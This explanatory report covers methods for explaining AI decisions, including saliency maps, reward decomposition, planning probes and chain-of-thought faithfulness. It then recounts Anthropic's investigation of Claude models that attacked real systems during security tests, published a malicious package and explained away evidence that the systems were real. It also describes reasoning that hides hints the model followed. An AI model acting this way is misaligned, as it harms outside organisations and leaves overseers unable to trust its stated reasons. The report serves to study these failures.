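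The absence of a suspicious word from the lens's output proves little. Each direction stands for one token, so the basic lens can miss a concept that takes several. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable. Since the model can do a great deal with the J-space suppressed, a routine refusal might not depend on it at all. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Some token positions in the original average add a lot of noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey group similar activations, calculate a separate average for each group and largely discard the groups that give poor results. In their tests, the new lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

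### Looking for the causes of unwanted behaviour

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

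One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act that way.

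Answering such narrow questions can be easier than explaining the whole computation. If an investigator suspects that a model mistook a real computer system for part of a test, they can look for signs of that belief, suppress them and see whether the model still attacks. The result could show whether the belief mattered, even if most of the computation remains unexplained. This approach works less well when nobody has a suspicion to test, and an attribution graph of the whole decision was meant to help in that case.

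## Methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents

When the bank's agent lowers a customer's credit limit, the customer may want to know which entry in the file prompted it. A manager may ask whether the cut brings in more interest or avoids a loss, and an investigator may ask which past customers' data led the agent to learn to make it. These questions need different methods, most of which researchers have developed on games, where they can replay a situation, change one thing and watch what the agent does next.

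### What the agent responded to

Saliency maps for agents work much like those for photographs. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. They blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much its score $z_a$ for each possible action $a$ changes:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

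Suppose an agent gives "left" a score of 2.0 and "right" a score of 1.0, and blurring the ball changes these to 1.4 and 1.2. The saliency of the ball is then ½(0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.2. Repeating this across the screen gives the saliency map.

One agent won more than 95% of its points at Pong, a table tennis game, often with a shot that the programmed opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is completely predictable. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could have been using the ball's position from earlier frames, which the map would not show.

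The researchers got better evidence from a test with a known answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that gave away a strong player's next move, and trained agents to copy that player. Control agents saw random pixels instead. The two kinds of agent played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart, but saliency maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy. With saliency maps added to the videos, 58.1% did.

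Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored whole objects instead of patches. They painted over one object at a time, such as a ghost in Ms. Pacman, and recorded whether the agent's estimate of its future reward rose or fell. When 40 people judged whether a set of maps of these scores belonged to a video clip, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

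Saliency maps are easy to overinterpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Only three of these claims came with further evidence. The other 43 may be true, but some are hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

To show how researchers could test such claims, Atrey and colleagues drew three hypotheses from the maps and tested them by editing the games themselves rather than the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the screen, the highlighting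 changed considerably. This is evidence against the agent having learned a general concept of a tunnel, although the researchers measured changes in the maps, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with false numbers in four ways. The agent then earned less reward, by amounts that depended on the change, yet the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but they didn't show how. Measurements over 1,000 frames also did not consistently support the impression that enemies close to the player stood out more than distant ones, and moving the enemies made almost no difference to their saliency. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

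Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build several checks into one procedure. They add up the saliency of the pixels in each object over a fixed set of 50 screens, and repeat this as training proceeds. Because the screens never change, any change in the totals must come from the weights. The edges in the screens stay the same too, which helps with the problem that some saliency maps mostly trace edges. They also repeat the main results with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout.

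The totals differed between training algorithms and revealed strategies that the reward had accidentally encouraged. In a simulated human body with both vision and a sense of its own position, they showed that the agent relied too heavily on a redundant sense. These patterns matched measurable differences in behaviour. An investigator could use the method to find out when in training an agent began to depend on something, which a map of the finished agent can't show.

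### Which aim the action served

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a road and can either wait or cross. Its designers reward it for speed and penalise it for accidents. An ordinary agent might estimate the total future reward for each action and take the action with the higher estimate. An agent that uses reward decomposition keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward.

| Expected reward | Wait | Cross | Advantage of waiting |
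|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Speed | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The totals show only that waiting is better by 2, while the separate values also show that its gain in safety is larger than its loss in speed.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed showing these differences as a bar chart. For cases with many kinds of reward, they also proposed picking out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. If waiting also had an advantage of 1 in battery use and 0.5 in wear, this set would still contain only safety, because safety's advantage of 5 is more than the total disadvantage of 3.

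The separate estimates are only useful if they describe what the robot will really do next. After each action, the training program moves the estimate $Q_c$ for each kind of reward $c$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a').$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward of that kind just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $a^+$ is the next action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, under the usual conditions for this type of learning, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks.

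An older method, HRA, updates each estimate as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that kind of reward alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The separate estimates showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so the agent could not collect any gold afterwards. Walking into the wall seemed to keep both options open, because HRA calculated each estimate as if the agent would go for that reward next.

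If an agent always takes the action with the highest total, the bars show the numbers it compares. The explanation is then faithful but incomplete, because it doesn't show why crossing scores −6 for safety. The cause could be an approaching car or a shadow that the network treats as a car.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the same idea to agents with a critic, splitting the critic's estimates to help designers see why training fails. For these agents, the bars are weaker evidence about individual actions, because the critic does not choose the actions and its estimates can suggest the wrong goal, as they did in CoinRun.

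People seem to find the bars useful. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study of 124 people, those who saw reward bars understood the agent significantly better than those who didn't. Saliency maps also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.086). *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that, in both environments it tested, the bars helped people judge what agents preferred.

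This method would suit the bank's agent, because the agent's reward is interest minus losses. For a lower credit limit in March, the bars might show less interest but a larger saving in losses, without showing when either happens. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) adds the timing by estimating the expected outcome at each future step, both for the action taken and for the alternatives. The bank could then explain that it expects to lose interest from April onwards, and that the default it expects to avoid would most likely happen around December.

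### Which experience taught it

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traced decisions to past trajectories by retraining. When an agent collects its own data, removing an early event would change the later data. The paper avoided this problem by using offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

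Retraining the agent once for every trajectory left out would take too long, so the researchers first group similar trajectories. One network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups the trajectories whose lists are close together. For each group, the researchers then train a new agent on the data without that group, keeping the starting weights and settings the same. For the decision in question, they find the agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If there are several, they pick the one whose missing group changes the data set least when removed, and attribute the decision to that group.

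Suppose one group in the bank's records consists of customers who lost a job soon after the bank raised their limits. The method attributes the cut in the March customer's limit to this group if an agent trained without the group would have left the limit alone, but leaving out any other single group would still produce an agent that cut it.

In a grid world with 60 trajectories, three of the ten groups accounted for all the attributions. Some of the selected trajectories ran through distant parts of the grid, so searching for past visits to the same square would have missed them.

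The results for Seaquest, a submarine game, are harder to interpret. Each of the eight retrained agents chose a different action from the original agent in 90% to 94% of situations. If leaving out any group changes nearly every action, a changed action is little help in identifying which group mattered. Retraining on the full data with a different seed would show how much of the change comes from retraining itself. The two groups whose removal changed the data least received 57% of the attributions. When either one was left out, the agent's expected reward at the start of a game was slightly higher than with all the data.

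Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid world to choose the trajectory that best explained an action. The participants chose one that the method had identified 70% of the time. The researchers attribute the other 30% to people failing to identify what had influenced the agent, but this assumes that the method was right.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* and found partial support for three of its claims, including that distant trajectories can influence a decision. They could not support its claim that people correctly identify the trajectories responsible for a decision.

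*Know your Trajectory* (2025) raises the problem that even a correct attribution may not mean much to a person if the group of trajectories has no obvious theme. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore first splits trajectories into shorter behaviours and attributes decisions to those. *TREX* (2026) develops trajectory explanations for agents with several objectives.

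When an investigator has no particular decision in mind, HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, can suggest where to start. It picks out the moments when the agent's choice of action could most affect future reward and shows what happened around them.

### Whether it was part of a plan

Some game-playing programs contain a model of the game and search through possible moves, so a developer can log the search and read the plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues investigated whether an agent without such a model can learn to plan. Their agent played a version of Sokoban in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

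The researchers guessed that, for each square, the agent would represent the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. To test this, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. Each probe received only the 32 values that one layer stored for one square, and chose one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never). It had 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself.

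The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. When plotted on the board, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan. In some levels, the agent first planned a route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

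A probe can find information that a network stores but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

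| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, so the result for boxes in the first layer is less convincing than the others. Overall, the results are still strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. The probes also began to detect these plans at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

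In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Certain sets of internal values each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can replace them.

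An investigator could therefore trace one push to the path it belongs to, and the path to the weights that built it. This explanation is unusually complete for a neural network. These networks store their values in a grid that matches the board, which helped the researchers know where to look. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but say it is still unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

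### Concepts that people don't have

In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They found many human concepts in its network, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, and tracked when each appeared during training. But probes can only find concepts that somebody thinks to look for, and a program that plays better than any person may also use ideas that people don't have.

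In 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, which considers many possible continuations before each move. They searched its internal activations for directions that separated the continuations it preferred from those it rejected, and treated these directions as candidate concepts. They kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Then they picked chess positions that illustrated each concept.

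Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. They did better on the new ones. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than from a definition. An expert might learn to predict a system's choices this way without being able to explain them, which wouldn't help the bank tell an applicant why it refused them.

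### Evidence from outside games

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of these, 88 concern policies in a readable form, such as decision trees. Researchers have no agreed way to classify the methods and little agreement on how to test them. In 2023, Vouros called for common experimental protocols, and Deshmukh and colleagues noted that they had no established benchmark for their method.

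Studies of explanations measure different things. Some test whether people can match a map to a video or whether they choose the same explanation as the method. Others change the agent or its situation and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Only the second kind gives much evidence about faithfulness, because people can agree with an explanation that is wrong.

Some explanation methods have been applied outside games. Deshmukh and colleagues included a simulated running robot. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model the separate reward estimates so that it can explain a robot's choices. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses reward decomposition for agents that adjust video compression. But the most careful tests of faithfulness discussed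 here all used games (Breakout, Amidar and Sokoban).

One reason is that researchers can restore any moment of a game and play on from there. The bank can edit a customer's file and check whether the agent would still cut the limit, but it can't find out how the same customer would have behaved until December with the old limit. It would have to simulate the customer, and the explanation would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

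Some of the same experiments work on language model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using tools. An investigator can replace one file or tool result, rerun the agent and see whether it still takes the action. This tests what the agent responded to more directly than a saliency map over 100,000 tokens. Reading a plan and then changing it can also work, as in the experiments on Claude's rhymes, but it is harder than in Sokoban, where a plan consists of a few possible directions on each of 64 squares. Nobody has a list of everything that a plan to repair a program might contain.

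Reward decomposition should be useful for language models, since developers often add up several rewards during training. However, GRPO has no critic, so there are no estimates of future reward to split, and a developer would have to train them separately. Trajectory attribution would be harder to apply, because it needs a fixed set of recorded data and a separate training run for each group of trajectories.

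## The model's own account of its reasons

An Atari agent outputs only moves, but a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. If the bank's model wrote "the debt is half a year's income, which is too high" and then refused the loan, this chain of thought would be much easier to read than a graph of the model's features. But it traces the decision only if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the refusal.

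A chain of thought should be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. When Claude described how it had added 36 and 59, it had already given its answer, so the description could not have affected the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model draws on it for every later token. But the model can also draw on the application, so something in it can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

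### Slipping in a hint

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a known cause to the model's input. Suppose the bank's model approves an application. The bank adds a note reading "The branch manager would turn this one down", runs the model again with everything else fixed, and gets a refusal. The note must have caused the refusal, so if the new reasoning mentions only the debt, it has left out the cause.

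Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with one of two cues, either worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) or a remark suggesting an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In one question, a model had to judge whether a sentence about a footballer shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, it correctly linked the phrase to football. With the cue, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to another sport and chose (A), "implausible". The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

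Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. For hints presented as answers obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41% and 19%.

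Some answers change by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose there are four options, 20% of answers switch to the hinted one, and 4% switch to one of the other two. Chance then accounts for about 2% per option, so the hint caused only 90% of the switches to the hinted answer. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 18% of all switches to that answer, the corrected rate is 0.18/0.9 = 20%.

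Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude admit to using hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

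An auditor can use rates like these to estimate how likely it is that a factor affected a decision when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose a note from the manager changes 10 of every 100 loan decisions, and the model's reasoning mentions the note in a quarter of those 10 and in no others. Of the 97.5 decisions whose reasoning doesn't mention the note, 7.5 still depended on it. Finding no mention of the note therefore lowers the probability that a decision depended on it only from 10% to 7.7%.

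### Tasks that need the writing

A model can follow a hint to option (C) without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. A model with 60 layers can perform at most 60 layers of calculation for each token. Results from the late layers can return to the early ones only through the token that the model writes and then reads back. If a harder task takes too many steps for one pass, the calculation therefore has to go through the text.

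Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should preserve monitorability, meaning how well a reader can use a model's written reasoning to detect or predict what it does. Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. If a model needs 40 steps to plan a fraud, a reader may catch it from a few of them, even if the text omits others.

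METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, supported this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It repeated the hint tests with hints that were hard to decode, and the models nearly always wrote out the decoding steps. By this standard, the model's written reasoning is weaker evidence in the loan refusal. Comparing a debt with an income takes so little calculation that the model could decide in one pass and then write almost any explanation.

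Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, models may learn to write such reasoning without changing their behavior. Developers can also reward reasoning unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, because of several misconfigurations, it had trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of training runs. The company has since added safeguards against this.

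GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Claude Mythos 5.2 has less need to write its reasoning down. A newer model may not have to write out its reasoning on a task where an older model did. An innocent-looking chain of thought from a newer model is therefore weaker evidence, and researchers have to keep measuring which tasks still require written reasoning.

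### A diagnosis that rested on the model's words

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how far to trust such reasoning in an investigation. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

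The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Simulated |
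| An internal research model | Attacked unrelated systems, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's systems after failing to abort an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). According to the prompt, there was no internet, and Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. It was cautiously encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

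Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the diagnosis. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

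The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and it had also missed a batch that staff discovered while collecting records for METR. The fourth incident was in that batch. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

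Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person more than 17 years without sleep, so the result depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude. The search found the four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents a search like this would miss.

### Four ways to question a transcript

For the three incidents it had reported in July, Anthropic combined four methods.

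| Method | What the investigators did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the reasoning before each action | A model doesn't write down everything that affects it |
| Questioning | Cut the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question from a person and let the model answer | The answers change with the wording |
| Editing and rerunning | Changed the evidence in the transcript and let the model continue, many times | The edited situation may be unrealistic, and earlier misconduct remains in the transcript |
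| Inspecting internal values | Translated the model's activations into words | The tools can invent details or give only single words |

Other models graded most of the results because there were too many for people to read. Comparisons between two conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

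### Evidence that the model explained away

Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. At action 81, the model noted that something looked like the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

To see whether the model could have recognised that it was using real systems, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs its tools had returned during the run. The copies saw each output alone, without the rest of the transcript, and judged that 79% probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only three outputs, about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

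This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. Suppose that prompt reasonably put the odds against the real internet at 1,000 to 1, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. One or two outputs should hardly have changed the model's mind. But ten independent ones would multiply the odds by

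$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

and make the two explanations about equally likely. The outputs in the run were not all independent, but there were hundreds of them, and the model never seriously returned to the question.

The research model allows a fairer comparison because it used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real. During that period, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% of the same evidence that way. When the investigators replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

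Mythos 5's answers to questions inserted into its transcript changed over time. Shortly after committing to uploading the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. This share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary. The evidence had not suddenly changed, so the jump suggests that the model's earlier text had been sustaining its stated view.

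The share of answers acknowledging possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when the question came with an assurance that the answer was a private note. Whenever the model admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and declared the environment certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that the target was real, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

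Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all be honest reports of one belief, and an investigator who asked only once could have received either answer.

### Rerunning with edited evidence

Reading the transcript and questioning the model both rely on what the model says about its reasons. Editing the transcript tests whether those reasons caused its behavior. If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought the internet was a simulation, making the internet look real should have changed its behavior.

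Anthropic chose two points in the run, action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. At each point, Anthropic added details to the preceding output, such as genuine-looking or fake certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, evidence of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the model went ahead in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, and neither kind of evidence had a significant effect.

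So the edits changed what the model wrote about its situation but not what it did. This is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis, because it comes from an intervention rather than from anyone's reading of the text. The stated belief may still have had some effect, since the model could write that a target might be real while thinking it very unlikely. When the investigators made a stronger edit, adding a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though it still looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns.

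Another edit suggested a different cause. The investigators inserted a message reminding the model to act only on the systems named in its task, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The reminder had lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of the evidence. The other two incidents showed the same pattern. A model would be unlikely to list momentum among its reasons, and no single sentence in the transcript would reveal it.

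For the research model, reruns undermined the most encouraging finding from July. The investigators restarted the model many times from the moment when it had recognised a real company and stopped. Within ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions with probability

$$1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 68\%.$$

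If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they were. Either way, the July report treated a rare outcome in one transcript as a possible sign of progress.

The research model's stated belief had a strong effect on its behavior, unlike that of Mythos 5. It stopped in every rerun when the investigators started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement was that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of reruns, so inserting text may itself have had some effect, but not nearly enough to explain the jump to 100%.

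The instructions also affected the model's behavior. In another experiment, they allowed the model to end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. An investigator who looked only at the model's reasoning would have missed this effect, because the original instructions gave the model no such choice to reason about.

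Opus 4.7 had never claimed that its target was simulated. When asked in inserted questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. The reruns supported this account, since its behaviour depended more on permission than on evidence that the company was real. An official record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model engaged the target, which was 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A banner prohibiting access lowered the rate to 23%, and most of that engagement was harmless reading. A forceful note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

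The model's reason was therefore roughly faithful but badly founded. Only 1.5% of reruns included any doubt about the company's ownership or the model's own authorisation. When the investigators asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that nobody had. A faithful chain of thought can still contain a bad reason, and an applicant refused a bank loan may find it more useful to identify that reason than to know that the model stated it accurately.

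These experiments do not reproduce the incidents exactly. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. The reruns also began in the middle of a transcript, so the model may have committed some of the misconduct because it was continuing its own earlier behavior in that transcript.

### Weak signals from inside the model

Anthropic also used two methods to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

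The lens found words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder descriptions covered 234 actions at which the model referred to a simulation. For 44 of these actions (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not.

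The signals agree with the reruns but add little evidence. The difference on the lens is small, and the autoencoders' descriptions can include made-up details. In another test, the model called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers, and the autoencoders' descriptions said it was building a justification in 103 of them. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

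The research model's answers provided a partial check. The model wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but it continued with the task in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 contained a steady signal of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped contained none. However, if that comparison used only the other 15 answers, the same rate would produce fewer than one signal on average.

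Researchers have more experience interpreting the chain of thought and the answers to questions, so Anthropic trusts these more than reruns or internal signals. That seems sensible for the internal signals but is harder to accept for the reruns, since it was the reruns that exposed the gap between Mythos 5's stated belief and its actions.

### No single cause in training

The investigators then tried to trace the biased reasoning back to training. They measured how often the behaviour appeared at different stages and compared versions of the model with different training, rather than scoring individual training examples as influence functions do.

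A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. In a typical case, the model concluded that a shortcut broke the instructions but that the tests would not check for it. If training had rewarded such reasoning, one would expect it to become more common. However, Anthropic says it is unclear how closely these mild forms relate to what happened in the incident, so the lower rate doesn't rule out training as a cause.

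A closer match appeared in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly when the model was operating a computer or website. In these episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in a sandbox "anyway". The model was right about the sandbox. Many of its training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But this behaviour also became less common during training, and other models trained in simulated environments without becoming as reckless as Mythos 5.

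An experiment gave clearer evidence about what could have prevented some of it. Anthropic has training environments that make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these environments and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the investigators went back to a checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning and trained from there with a larger set of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the median score fell from 6 at the checkpoint to 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

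Anthropic now thinks that leaving the environments out was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. This traces part of the behaviour to a human choice, though nobody can say which training episodes produced it. The experiment shows that more of this training would have helped on average, but it doesn't show that it would have stopped this particular upload.

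In August, Anthropic had proposed another cause: flawed training environments that let models earn rewards by cheating. To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, and the model then attacked simulated systems in ways that the company's released models did not. This kind of training can therefore cause severe misconduct, but the experiment does not show whether it caused the misconduct of Mythos 5. The September assessment found no single root cause.

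### A second incident and outside investigators

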